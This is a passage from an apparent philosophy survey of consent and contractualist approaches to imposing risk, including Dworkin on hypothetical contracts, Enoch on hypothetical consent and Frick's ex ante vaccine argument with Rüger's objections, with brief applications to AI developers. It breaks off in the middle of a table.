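This works well when stakes are unequal. A family that would lose its home to the railway should have more say than a commuter who would save five minutes. It helps much less when a project could kill everyone. If having one's life at stake is enough for a veto, everyone has a veto and Hansson's problem returns. If it is not enough, people with equal stakes get equal power, which amounts to an ordinary vote. Varelius left it open whether an emergency such as a war could outweigh a person's claim to her own life. Hansson could also reply that people who lose a vote, weighted or not, have not consented to the result.

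### Consent to a changed climate

The closest parallel to AI in this literature is geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This would affect everyone, including people not yet born, and nobody could opt out. The Oxford Principles, a leading set of guidelines, nonetheless say that researchers should ideally get the prior informed consent of the people their work affects.

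Wong argues in *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016) that critics too quickly assume that consent must be explicit, meaning that each person directly agrees. He finds that standard practically impossible to meet. Researchers cannot ask future generations, and they cannot properly inform living people about effects that scientists do not understand. It is also hard to see how agreement can be voluntary when people cannot opt out.

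A second option is implied consent, which planners infer from how people behave elsewhere. On this reasoning, if the public already accepts a technology about as risky as spraying sulphates, it has in effect accepted the spraying. Wong points out that this requires an objective way to compare the two risks, which is not available when nobody knows the probabilities. It also assumes that the values people act on in one part of life, such as buying and selling, carry over to others and stay the same over time. And it lets experts infer consent without asking the public. A developer who argued that people accept the dangers of AI because they accept those of nuclear power would face all these objections.

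Hypothetical consent is the easiest kind to obtain because nobody has to be asked. But everyone would have to accept the imagined conditions, such as full rationality, as fair, and Wong doubts that they would. Altering the planet's climate raises questions about what makes a good life and a good society, and reasonable people give incompatible answers.

Wong argues that the choice between the three depends on a person's political ideals, and he does not make it himself. Someone who thinks a decision is legitimate only if everyone subject to it can take part in making it will want explicit consent. Someone who favours representative democracy may be satisfied if people would accept the institutions that decide. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer require researchers to secure the global public's consent "in some appropriate form" before a large experiment. According to Wong, they first meant informed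 consent and later replaced it with approval by legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights.

This is a useful warning against treating "nobody agreed" as the end of the argument. But it also tempts developers to pick whichever kind of consent they can get. An institution that represents everyone affected has some claim to decide for them, whereas a company that has merely imagined their agreement does not. The dispute over geoengineering has continued since. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that other considerations can override the need for consent.

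### Contracts that nobody made

Rawls had asked what principles people would choose from behind the veil of ignorance, a situation he called the "original position". Dworkin argued in *The Original Position* (1973) that even if people would choose Rawls's principles, this is not itself a reason to hold them to those principles, because a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". A signature is itself a reason to hold someone to a contract, even if she misjudged her interests, but that reason is missing if she merely would have signed. The considerations that would have led her to sign may still justify imposing the terms, but the fact that she would have signed adds nothing to that justification.

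His best example is a game of poker in which two players discover, halfway through a hand, that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player says that his opponent would have agreed to abandon such hands if asked beforehand. That may be true, but it does not bind the second player. It only draws attention to the fairness and good sense of abandoning the hand. If the second player would have agreed only because he was desperate to play and his opponent insisted, then he is lucky that nobody asked, and the fact that he would have agreed is no argument for abandoning the hand.

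In another example, a man does not know on Monday that his painting is valuable, and would sell it for $100 if anyone asked. On Tuesday he learns its value. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, a developer could not hold people to a risk they would have accepted before they learned how dangerous it was.

Dworkin thought imagined consent was sometimes relevant. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, it matters whether the man would agree to a transfusion. His imagined answer reflects what he wants at the time and in the circumstances in which the doctor acts, so he loses nothing by not being asked.

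A defender of Rawls can reply that the original position was never meant to bind anyone. Rawls said that it brings together conditions on fair principles that people already accept, or could come to accept on reflection. Dworkin considered this reply and concluded that the original position must point to some independent argument for the principles. He granted that showing that a principle is in everyone's interest would be a sound argument for its fairness.

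That concession is important for ex ante contractualism, because the doctors in the medical lottery justify treatment by appealing to each patient's interest, not to an agreement. Dworkin distinguished two senses of "interest", which match the ex ante and ex post points of view. Before a race, a gambler's "antecedent" interest is to back the horse that offers the best odds, and his "actual" interest is to back the one that will win. Dworkin thought it unfair to hold someone to a choice that was in her antecedent interest after she has learned more. For example, it would be unfair to take her ticket on a long shot that is about to win and pay her only what it was worth before the race. The doctors escape this objection because they act before anyone knows the outcome.

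### Refusals that do not count

In his 2008 book *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund proposed what he called "normative consent". Consent is void if someone extracts it with a threat, and Estlund suggested that a refusal can be void too, if it is morally wrong to refuse. Someone who wrongly refuses to accept another person's authority is then bound by it as if she had accepted it. In his example, a flight attendant starts directing the rescue after a plane crash and tells an unhurt passenger to do as she says. The passenger ought to agree, so he is under her authority even if he refuses.

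The main reply is that consent is then redundant. If the passenger must follow instructions because injured people need organised help, their need explains his duty, and the agreement he should have given adds nothing. Gopal Sreenivasan raised a similar objection in 2009, and Enoch thinks Estlund's theory is especially vulnerable to it. Estlund's test is what a person *ought* to agree to, which already depends on the reasons for agreeing.

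Even if Estlund is right about authority, his idea does not easily extend to risk. A man may be wrong to refuse to give blood to his dying brother, but the hospital still may not take it by force. His refusal protects his body even if it is wrong, although the passenger's wrongful refusal does not release him from his duty to help. A developer that exposes people to a risk of death is more like the hospital, because it does something to them rather than merely giving them instructions. Before declaring their refusal void, the developer would also have to show that refusing is wrong, and someone who values her life and doubts the promised benefits is unlikely to accept that.

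### When imagined consent matters

Enoch sets out the two standard objections to hypothetical consent before trying to answer them. One is that consent is a power, and a power has its usual effect only when somebody uses it. A thirsty person gets no relief from water that would have been there in other circumstances. The other is the redundancy objection, which he states more exactly:

1. A doctor may give an unconscious patient blood because the patient would consent.
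2. The patient would consent because of certain reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the doctor may give the blood because of the patient's reasons, and the hypothetical consent does no work.

Enoch accepts everything except the last clause. A substance's solubility in water depends on its physical structure. But solubility can still be the best explanation of what happens in a cell, because any other structure that made the substance soluble would have had the same effect. Likewise, a patient might want the transfusion because she loves life, fears death or has a philosophy paper to finish. If the doctor may proceed whichever of these is her reason, what matters is that she would consent.

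Enoch compares two unconscious patients to show that what a person would consent to sometimes matters. Both would refuse blood if they were awake, and both would benefit equally from it. One is a Christian Scientist whose religion is central to how she sees herself. The other is terrified of needles and regards the fear as a nuisance he would gladly lose. Giving blood to the second patient seems fine to Enoch, but giving it to the first seems at least more troubling, because her refusal would express a commitment she identifies with. Enoch calls the value at stake *nonalienation*, meaning that a person's life should follow her own deep commitments.

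One could object that the patient's deep commitments alone explain the judgment, and that hypothetical consent adds nothing. Enoch answers with a Christian Scientist who is just as devout but weak-willed, and who would give in and ask for blood if he were conscious. His case seems different both from a believer who would hold firm and from someone with no objection to transfusions, which suggests that commitments and hypothetical consent both count. Enoch admits that his intuitions about this case are unclear, so it is weak evidence. But he adds that he hardly minds which explanation is right, since a doctor who follows a patient's deep commitments gives defenders of hypothetical consent most of what they wanted.

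Autonomy also includes what Enoch calls *sovereignty*, meaning that some decisions belong to a particular person. His daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. She may be right, and salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments. But if he insists, the decision is his, even if he would have decided otherwise under better conditions. Hypothetical consent therefore cannot satisfy the concern for sovereignty, though it can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation.

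Enoch thinks politics involves both concerns, and sovereignty above all. A dictator who ruled in line with all his subjects' deepest commitments would still be a dictator, because they would have no say. Enoch concludes that attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent are hopeless.

A developer would do badly on both counts. Some people would gladly take the risk for a chance at a much longer life, while others have religious or personal reasons to refuse. The developer does not know everyone's commitments, and no single policy could follow them all. Sovereignty is an even greater obstacle, because most of these people are conscious and able to answer. But the comparison with the salt is imperfect, because Enoch's dinner mainly affects him, while one person's veto over a new technology also decides what happens to everyone else. Sovereignty therefore explains why each person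 should have a say, but does not show that each must have a veto.

### Three things consent can do

These arguments often address different points because consent has several purposes. One is to protect people's interests. People usually know a good deal about their own lives, and someone who can say no is hard to exploit. Nozick's argument about compensation relies on this purpose, since Belinda's power to refuse gets her a better price. If protection were the only purpose of consent, a careful enough calculation of each person's prospects could replace it, at least when the people making the calculation are competent and honest.

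Consent also respects a person's authority over her own life. Doctors must obey a Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood that would save her, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Informed Consent* observes that protection cannot explain why. Nor do patients have a veto because they make better medical decisions. Plato argued that people who need governing should go to someone able to govern, just as the sick should go to a physician. Defenders of democracy can reply that large numbers of voters are collectively wise, but a patient decides alone, usually knows less than her doctors, and still has a veto. A calculation cannot replace consent here, however accurate it is, because it does not let her decide. Hansson's dilemma concerns how much of this authority people can keep when they share a risk.

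Finally, consent transfers some responsibility for the outcome. Dworkin's point about contracts depends on this, since it is fair to hold a person to a bad bargain largely because she made it. If a patient dies of a complication she knew about and accepted, her surgeon can say that she chose to run the risk. He cannot say this if he hid the danger from her, and he remains responsible for his own mistakes either way. Doctors who put the medicine in the town's water without asking can tell the family of a resident who dies that it was the best bet for her, but not that she chose it. The doctors made the choice, so they must answer for the result, and paying compensation is one way to do so.

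## From actual victims to expected burdens in contractualism, 1982 to 2015

Contractualists have disagreed about how the town's doctors could justify their choice to a resident who dies from medicine she never agreed to take. Scanlon at first thought the doctors had to justify their choice from the standpoint of whoever ends up worst off, which makes most risks very hard to defend. Several philosophers later argued that the doctors need only justify it in light of the resident's prospects when they chose. Scanlon had moved towards this view by 2013.

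### The Losers' complaint

In a 1982 paper, Scanlon considered a principle, A, that a self-interested person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone, as in one of Harsanyi's arguments. Some people, "the Losers", end up extremely badly off under A, while under an alternative, E, nobody would do nearly as badly. If Losers are rare, A may still be the better bet for everyone beforehand, but Scanlon thought the Losers seem to have a reasonable complaint against it.

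*What We Owe to Each Other* applied this idea to activities that benefit many people but may seriously harm some. To assess a principle that permits such an activity, one has to consider it from the standpoint of someone the activity seriously injures. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019) explains that Scanlon also had a particular worry about judging principles in advance. Suppose a government forces a few randomly chosen people to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. Each person's chance of selection is tiny and everyone benefits from the discoveries, so the scheme may improve everybody's prospects. If only prospects counted, nobody could reasonably reject it.

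Scanlon thought people may do some things that will injure someone. The legal scholar Barbara Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012), compares two of his examples. In one, live wires at a television station have trapped a man called Jones and are causing him severe pain. Freeing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for twenty minutes, while waiting until the match ends would leave him in pain for an hour. Scanlon thought the station must free him now, no matter how many people are watching. In the other, a company wants to build new transmission towers to improve reception, and some of its workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's. Scanlon thought the company could go ahead if it took adequate precautions and the workers accepted the risk.

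Both judgements are sensible, but it is hard to say which precautions are adequate. The company could always work more slowly or buy better harnesses. To decide when it has done enough, someone has to weigh the cost of doing more against the danger that remains. A worker who knew she would fall would have no reason to accept precautions that still let her fall.

### A mine in a field

In 1998, the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz tried to say when a victim's complaint should count in full. In her main example, a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine. If the mine stays, it will certainly injure one of them seriously, but nobody knows which one. Only one villager can operate the device that removes mines. She is weak and the weather is bad, so she will certainly catch pneumonia if she goes out. The injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia.

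Suppose the pneumonia is a loss of 1 and the injury a loss of 10. Each labourer has a 1% chance of injury and so, judged ex ante, a complaint of only 0.1 against leaving the mine where it is. The villager is certain to fall ill if she goes out, so her complaint against going is 1. This implies that she may stay in bed, which seems wrong. Reibetanz argued that because everyone knows one of the labourers will be hurt, not knowing which one is no reason to discount that labourer's complaint. That complaint is 10, so the villager should go.

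Reibetanz allowed discounting when nobody knows whether anyone will be harmed. A contractualist could then accept a small, isolated risk, such as one careful drive across town. But this amendment rarely applies to activities that involve millions of people, because somebody is almost certain to be harmed.

### What would have to stop

Ashford (2003) argued in *The demandingness of Scanlon’s contractualism* that a central feature of the theory would make it extremely demanding in any society that could realistically exist. Among other things, she criticized its treatment of risks such as those from aviation, which the ex post view seems to forbid for the same reason it seems to forbid driving.

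An example of Fried's shows why Reibetanz's amendment does not avoid this result. Suppose a flu vaccine kills one in every million people who receive it, and doctors plan to vaccinate ten million, so they should expect about ten deaths. If one considers a single injection, the patient's complaint counts for almost nothing because harm is so unlikely, but if one considers the whole programme, the victim's complaint counts in full because harm is practically certain. Fried objects that these are two descriptions of the same acts, so the choice between them should not decide whether the acts are permissible.

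She also doubts that certain harm is a separate category. Someone who fires a gun at another person's head will almost certainly kill him, but the gun may misfire or a metal plate in his skull may deflect the bullet. If every harm is uncertain beforehand, a contractualist who leaves uncertain harms to another theory has almost nothing left to judge.

Fried concludes that on the ex post view someone can veto virtually every action, which the philosopher John Broome had called "moral gridlock". This problem is worse than the one Hansson found in requiring everyone's consent, because a future victim whom nobody can yet identify could stop a project even if no living person objects.

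Contractualists had tended to assume they were committed to the ex post view because they compare individuals' complaints and let people know who they are. Fried replies that this does not settle *when* the justification should happen. In the case of the swimmers trapped by the tide, Jane might agree beforehand that a lifeguard should save the larger group, then object after finding herself alone on the other rock. She is the same person, with the same character and aims, at both times, so a contractualist who wants to justify the rule to her needs a reason to address her at one time rather than the other.

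But Fried doesn't think the ex ante view solves the problem. When everyone faces similar risks and benefits, the policy that gives each person the best prospects usually also produces the greatest expected total welfare. The contractualist then reaches the same answer as the utilitarian, though for different reasons.

### Moving the justification forward

Contractualists who judge risks in advance have to explain why their approach does not permit the medical experiments. Two examples from the philosopher Frances Kamm show why this is difficult. A town considers letting its ambulances speed, which would save five patients for every pedestrian killed. Kamm thinks the town may allow this, since people often accept a small risk of death to improve their overall chance of survival. The town then considers forbidding drivers to brake for a pedestrian if the delay would kill five patients inside.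 The ratio of lives is the same, and each resident's prospects may again improve. Yet Kamm thinks this policy is wrong, because the driver would deliberately kill a particular person when the risk can no longer be in his interest.

In 2008, James Lenman argued that a policy has to be acceptable to each person at every time, not only when a town adopts it. A pedestrian in front of an ambulance can complain that the driver is not taking reasonable precautions against hurting him, and earlier agreement does not cancel that complaint. Lenman therefore gave people's prospects an important role, but he did not think a favourable calculation at the start could justify everything that followed.

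Kamm makes the same point about Ann and the headaches. A society may reasonably spend money on developing aspirin rather than on treating a rare fatal disease, because each person is sure to have headaches and very unlikely to get the disease. But if Ann already has the disease and a doctor can cure her, the doctor must not let her die to cure other people's headaches. The doctor could not explain letting her die by pointing out that forgoing research on her disease was once a good bet for her.

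Aaron James defended a more straightforwardly ex ante view in 2012. His main addition was a limited role for adding up different people's benefits, where Lenman's had been a condition about time. James thought some aggregation of this kind was both unavoidable and proper in public decisions, so he had to distinguish it from the kind that lets a utilitarian sacrifice Ann.

Rahul Kumar argued in 1999 that people may use whatever they know about themselves when they object to a principle, but that their reasons must be impartially justifiable. Fried takes this to mean that someone certain to be harmed may appeal only to the principle's effect on an average person's chances. She thinks this restriction turns the view back into ordinary aggregation.

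In 2015 Kumar built on Ashford's work to discuss a different problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's adaptation of his example, Jeb is an Amish farmer who wants nothing from modern life. He lives under a flight path that nobody consulted him about, and debris from a plane kills him. He had a complaint even before the accident, because the flights exposed him to a risk of death and gave him no benefit that he valued.

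One reply is to justify a broader principle to Jeb. He gains nothing from air travel, but he benefits from living in a society where people, including him, can pursue their own ways of life even when this exposes others to small risks. This reply is persuasive for falling debris, but less so as the danger grows, because the freedom to farm as he likes is worth little to Jeb if his neighbours' projects are likely to kill him.

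### A million children and three vaccines

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) gave the ex ante view its most detailed defence. In his main example, *Mass Vaccination*, a virus will kill a million young children unless doctors vaccinate them. The doctors can produce only one of three vaccines, and every child will receive it.

Vaccine 1 is certain to save every child's life, but the virus will permanently paralyse one leg of each child. Vaccine 2 gives every child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying because the vaccine does not work. One child's result has no effect on another's. Vaccine 3 is certain to leave 999,000 children unharmed, but a genetic peculiarity makes it useless for the other 1,000, and the doctors know who they are.

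Rüger gives full health a value of 10, life with one paralysed leg a value of 8 and death a value of 0. With Vaccine 2, a child's expected well-being is

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99.

| | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected well-being of each of the 1,000 children with the genetic peculiarity | 8 | 9.99 | 0 |
| Expected well-being of each other child | 8 | 9.99 | 10 |
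| Expected number of deaths | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected total well-being | 8,000,000 | 9,990,000 | 9,990,000 |

Frick's rule then works as follows:

1. For each person, take what she could lose under one option compared with another, and multiply it by the probability that she will lose it.
2. For each option, find the largest expected loss that any one person has.
3. Choose the option whose largest expected loss is smallest.

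In symbols, using the notation for the ex ante Pareto principle, person i's complaint against option x compared with option y is

Cᵢ(x, y) = Σₛ p(s) × max(0, wᵢ(y, s) − wᵢ(x, s)).

The "max" means that only the scenarios in which she does worse under x contribute to her complaint.

Suppose first that the doctors can make only Vaccine 1 or Vaccine 2. Vaccine 1 leaves a child 2 points below full health, and Vaccine 2 would have given her a 0.999 chance of full health, so her expected loss is 2 × 0.999, or 1.998. A child who gets Vaccine 2 has a 0.001 chance of dying when she could have lived with a paralysed leg, a loss of 8 points, so her expected loss is 8 × 0.001, or 0.008. The expected loss is smaller with Vaccine 2, so the doctors should make that one.

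If the doctors must choose between Vaccine 1 and Vaccine 3, each child with the genetic peculiarity is certain to lose 8 points under Vaccine 3. Rüger points out that the loss is 8 rather than 10 because the alternative for these children is life with a paralysed leg. The other children lose only 2 points each under Vaccine 1, so the doctors should make Vaccine 1.

The remaining comparison is between Vaccine 2 and Vaccine 3. Under Vaccine 3, the largest expected loss is 10 × 0.999, or 9.99, for a child with the peculiarity. Under Vaccine 2, no child's expected loss exceeds 10 × 0.001, or 0.01. The largest expected loss under Vaccine 1 is 2, so with all three vaccines available, the doctors should again make Vaccine 2.

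No rival theory ranks the vaccines exactly this way. A utilitarian prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1 but is indifferent between Vaccine 2 and Vaccine 3, because they have the same expected total. An ex post contractualist prefers Vaccine 1 to both of the others, because some child is almost certain to die under Vaccine 2, and a child who dies loses more than a child whose leg is paralysed. The ex post view also gives little reason to prefer Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 3, since some child will die under each.

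Frick thinks it matters that doctors who choose Vaccine 3 would knowingly abandon particular children. If they choose Vaccine 2, they know that some children will die, but not which ones. Rüger later uses counterexamples to challenge the importance of this distinction.

Which vaccine the rule favours also depends on the value given to each outcome. With Rüger's figures, Vaccine 2 would remain the better choice until its failure rate reached 20%, or 200,000 expected deaths. Few people would choose a vaccine that failed 19% of the time so that the survivors could walk without crutches. Perhaps life with a paralysed leg is worth far more than 8, in which case the acceptable failure rate is much lower. Or perhaps parents are right to give a child's death more weight than an expected-value calculation allows. Either way, the doctors need more than the probabilities to work out how much risk is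 justifiable.

### Choosing for one child

Frick's main argument for Vaccine 2 starts with a case in which Clara is the only child the virus threatens, and her doctor can give her either vaccine. A doctor who cares only about Clara's good should choose Vaccine 2, because its expected value for her is 9.99, compared with 8 for Vaccine 1. If she is then unlucky, she has no reason to complain that the doctor chose badly.

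Each of the other 999,999 children faces the same choice as Clara, and their results do not affect hers. A doctor who considered each child in turn, with only that child's interests in mind, would choose Vaccine 2 every time. Frick concludes that the doctors can justify Vaccine 2 to every child. He also takes the argument to support the ex ante Pareto principle.

An ex post contractualist can reply that adding the other children matters because it makes a death practically certain. Frick finds this odd, since Vaccine 2 has become no more dangerous for Clara, and it is hard to see why she should have a strong complaint as one of a million patients if she had none as the only patient. Frick's reply is good when each child receives the same bet, but it doesn't help with Jeb, because nobody acting in his interests would choose the flight path.

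Rüger writes that the doctors can tell any child who receives Vaccine 2, including one who is now dying, "When we had to choose, we did what was in your own best interest." If the doctors had chosen Vaccine 1, they could not truthfully say this to any child. If they had chosen Vaccine 3, they could say it to most children, but not to the 1,000 whom they knew it would not help.

The sentence is about the child's interest and does not mention permission. It would be just as true if she or her parents had begged the doctors to use Vaccine 1. This is easy to overlook because the patients are young children, and people generally accept that someone else must decide what is best for them. If the doctors told the same thing to an adult who had refused Vaccine 2, she could believe them and still object that they had ignored her.

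A policy can also pass Frick's rule when the sentence is false. Suppose Jeb has a one-in-ten-million chance of dying from falling debris, and some traveller would lose 0.1 points of well-being without planes. Jeb's expected loss is at most 10 × 0.0000001, or 0.000001 points, far less than the traveller's, so the rule permits flying. But the airline can tell Jeb only that his expected loss was smaller than the traveller's would have been. That may be a good justification, though Jeb bears the risk for someone else's benefit, whereas Clara's doctors exposed her to a risk for her own.

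Both justifications depend on what people know, because Frick's probabilities reflect the available evidence rather than any randomness in nature. This might tempt the doctors not to look for evidence that would weaken their case. Frick considers a vaccine that doesn't work for children with certain genes. A very expensive test could identify these children. He thinks the doctors may use the vaccine without testing, because there are justifiable limits on what they must spend to learn more about each child. By the same reasoning, they could not skip a cheap and reliable test just to keep every child's prospects looking good.

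### One stage at a time

Frick still has to answer Scanlon's objection about medical experiments, and he does so with the *decomposition test*. The test divides a policy into the stages at which somebody has to act, and requires each act to be justifiable to everyone it affects, given what people know by that stage. A policy that improved everyone's prospects when it began still fails if any stage requires an unjustifiable act.

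Suppose the government's experiments would kill one person in 10,000, chosen at random, and raise everyone else's well-being by 0.01 points. Before the selection, each person has an expected loss of 10 × 0.0001, or 0.001, and an expected gain of almost 0.01, so the scheme looks like a good bet. But the government then draws Ann's name, and officials have to take her to the laboratory by force. If they do, she will lose 10 points. If they release her, nobody else will lose more than 0.01. The officials cannot justify this step to Ann, so the scheme fails the test.

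Mass Vaccination with Vaccine 2 passes. When a doctor injects Clara, the injection is still a good bet for her. No one has to harm or abandon a child at any stage knowing that the vaccine has failed that child. If new evidence showed before the injection that Vaccine 2 would not work for Clara, and a dose of Vaccine 1 had become available, the original calculation would not justify carrying on as planned.

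The test resembles Lenman's condition, but it applies to what people do at each stage rather than to whether everyone finds the policy acceptable at every moment. A child dying after Vaccine 2 may wish the doctors had chosen differently. If the doctors can do nothing more for her, her wish does not show that any of their acts was unjustifiable.

The test's verdict on Kamm's ambulance is less clear. When the pedestrian steps into the road, driving on will kill him and braking will kill the five patients. Each of the six stands to die, so comparing their losses one at a time produces a tie. Frick's test gives Kamm's answer only if a pedestrian who is run over has a stronger complaint than a patient whom the ambulance reaches too late. Many people think he does, but a contractualist has to add that judgement to the comparison of losses.

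If tests showed that an AI system was more dangerous than anyone had expected when training began, the developer would need a new justification before releasing it. The developer could not rely on the claim that starting the project had been a good bet for everyone.

Even with this test, the ex ante view has trouble with Reibetanz's minefield. The villager's certain pneumonia still counts for more than any labourer's 1% risk of a much worse injury, so the rule lets her stay in bed. According to Suikkanen, Frick accepts that some cases that mix different kinds of risk remain a problem. He suggests that contractualism describes only one kind of consideration that makes acts right. Other considerations, such as how many people a policy will hurt, could then outweigh it. The concession is reasonable, but it means that a policy that passes Frick's rule may still be wrong.

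In a later chapter, *Can Contractualism Be Saved?*, Fried accepts that judging acts by their expected rather than actual outcomes removes the paradox in Scanlon's original view, which made an act's wrongness depend on how it turned out. But she argues that the change creates equally serious problems and the new theory works only for a small set of stylised examples.

### Scanlon changes his mind

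Scanlon changed his own position in *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013). The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve had used an example to challenge Scanlon's account of responsibility, which relies on the value of having a choice. Scanlon replied that the example exposed a problem with how contractualists take account of risk, not with the value of choice. Rüger notes that Scanlon credited an earlier version of Frick's article for the change.

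In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets calling his theory "contractualism", because the name wrongly suggests that morality depends on an actual or hypothetical agreement. He thinks it depends on people's reasons to accept or reject principles. Even when he explains why promises must be voluntary, he gives consent no moral importance of its own. He argues that people have reason to want a choice because it protects them from commitments they do not want. On this view, doctors who cite a child's interests are not offering an inferior substitute for her agreement.

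Scanlon also gives up the strict one-by-one comparison of complaints, because he now thinks it contradicts his own idea that a principle must take everyone's reasons into account. His explanation of why the lifeguard must save the larger group of swimmers is a version of the reply that equal claims balance each other. This change does not oblige anyone to leave Jones in pain for the sake of television viewers, however many there are, because he thinks a stranger's momentary enjoyment is not relevant to whether one should relieve another person's great pain. But he has no general account of which interests are relevant, or of when many smaller harms outweigh a few greater ones.

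This change would affect Frick's procedure. If one policy exposes ten people to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death and another exposes a million people to the same risk, the largest expected loss to any one person is the same under both, so the procedure gives no reason to prefer either. Someone who extended Scanlon's new argument to risks could choose the policy that endangers ten people, because their complaints would offset only ten of the million complaints against the other policy.

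Another of Scanlon's arguments bears on the step from Clara to a million children. He asks whether people should be able to demand an organ from someone who would benefit less from keeping it. Thinking only of her own life, a person might reasonably accept a system in which she could demand an organ when she needed one but would sometimes have to give one up. She might just as reasonably prefer to keep her organs and not have that power. Scanlon argues that when both choices are reasonable, having sufficient reason to make one of them for herself does not settle whether she may impose it on others, who also have reason to want to choose for themselves.

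The same may be true of vaccines when the patients are adults. One person might accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to keep the use of both legs, while another refuses because her small children have no other parent. If both are reasonable, doctors who give Vaccine 2 to everyone can tell the mother that it had the higher expected value, but not that she had no good reason to choose differently or to want the choice to be hers.

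## Objections to judging risks by each person's prospects, 2013 to 2025

The mother who refuses Vaccine 2 objects before anyone has been harmed, but most of Frick's critics have worried more about the child who dies. His rule cuts that child's complaint to a thousandth of its full strength because, when the doctors choose, nobody knows which child will die. The critics ask why the doctors' ignorance should weaken her complaint.

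### What full information would change

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, attack the ex ante Pareto principle itself. In their example, a stranger called Teresa can save two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, from going completely blind. One medicine would leave both boys with poor sight. The other would leave one with excellent sight and one with very poor sight, and each boy is equally likely to be the lucky one. If excellent sight is worth 1, poor sight 0.8 and very poor sight 0.65, each boy's expected well-being from the second medicine is

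0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.825.

That is more than 0.8, so the principle favours the gamble.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Teresa should give the boys the safe medicine. They argue that if she knew Adam would be the lucky one, she should choose it for Bill's sake, because Bill would otherwise end up much worse off than Adam. If she knew Bill would be lucky, she should choose it for Adam's sake. So she knows what she would choose if she knew who would be lucky, and they regard it as a basic requirement of rationality that she make that choice now.

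Teresa might answer that a guardian who thought only of Adam would ask for the gamble, as would one who thought only of Bill. But suppose both guardians ask for the second medicine without knowing, as Teresa does, that it will favour Adam. She cannot justify her choice to Bill by citing his guardian's request, since the guardian would withdraw it if he knew what she knows. In the original case she cannot tell which guardian would change his mind if he knew the outcome, but she can be sure that one of them would.

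A contractualist need not agree about this example. Bill loses 0.15 if Teresa knowingly favours Adam, and Adam loses 0.2 if she does not, so someone who measures complaints only by the size of the loss would favour Adam. The argument is a greater threat when the unlucky person loses far more than anyone else gains, as in the town's medical lottery. A contractualist who knew which patient would get the lethal dose would withhold the medicine, whoever that patient was. On this principle, she should also withhold it when she does not know.

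Mass Vaccination is a less clear case. Vaccine 2 has about a 1 in 10^434 chance of working for all one million children. Doctors who knew that it would work for all of them would choose it, so doctors without that knowledge cannot say that full information would always favour Vaccine 1. It seems absurd for the decision to depend on such a remote possibility. But if near-certainty is enough, the argument needs a threshold for how near, and it loses its simplest justification, that no discovery could change the decision.

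Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that their argument does not apply when only one person is at risk, or when everyone would all gain or all lose together. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa with full information would choose the gamble if it was going to succeed and the safe medicine if it was not, but she could not know in advance which she would choose.

They also allow for Diamond's view that fair chances matter, since Teresa can consider those chances when she compares outcomes. This could help the ex ante side, because the gamble may be the better choice after all if a fair chance makes very poor sight sufficiently less unfair.

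Suppose Adam and Bill are adults and both ask for the gamble. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve tentatively conclude that Teresa still need not defer to them. Adam and Bill's preference depends on ignorance, and they have no right to decide how Teresa uses her own medicine. Her ownership is a good reason when a stranger is giving help, but a much weaker one when someone is exposing others to danger, because people have some right to decide what others may do to them.

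The role of the person choosing matters too. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms every two years for women in their forties, because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Routine screening would nonetheless have helped women with undiagnosed cancer, who end up among the worst off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think a doctor should not advise a patient to have a test whose expected harms to her outweigh its expected benefits. But public officials also have a duty to those who end up worst off. They might spend money on making screening less harmful, even if this took modest benefits from every woman and slightly worsened everyone's prospects.

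### Twenty-six glass boxes

Rüger challenges Frick's rule by changing what the doctors know. The rule forbids Vaccine 3 because the doctors know which 1,000 children it cannot help. In Rüger's variant, the doctors test every child, but a computer failure destroys the results before anyone reads them. Each child now has an expected well-being of 9.99, the same as with Vaccine 2, so the rule treats the two vaccines as equally good. Yet Vaccine 3 still has no chance of helping 1,000 of the children, and Rüger cannot see why losing the test results should make it acceptable.

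Rüger imagines two vaccines, each useless for a different group of 1,000 unidentified children. Doctors have no reason to prefer either, so they pick one at random. Before using it, they recover its test results, which identify the children it will fail. Rüger thinks they should not switch vaccines, because switching would only move the deaths from one group to the other. But Frick's rule, which judges a risk by each person's prospects, seems to require the switch, because the doctors now know which children the first vaccine will fail.

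Rüger's main example is *Glass Box Villain*. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. One hostage, Zeta, is in a box of ordinary glass, and the other 25 are in boxes of extra-heavy glass. He makes a bystander choose whether he fires at Zeta's box, which would kill her, or at the other 25. The heavy glass would stop the bullets, but splinters would permanently disfigure the people inside, reducing each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander refuses to choose, the villain will kill all 26. A contractualist should spare Zeta, because she would lose 10 points and nobody else would lose more than half a point.

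In the second version, the boxes are opaque, and neither the bystander nor the hostages know who is in the box made of ordinary glass. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there. If the villain fires at that box, each hostage's expected well-being is

25/26 × 10 + 1/26 × 0 ≈ 9.62.

If he fires at the other 25, it is

1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52.

| | Zeta, if her place is known | Each other hostage, if Zeta's place is known | Every hostage, if nobody knows who is where |
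|---|---|---|---|
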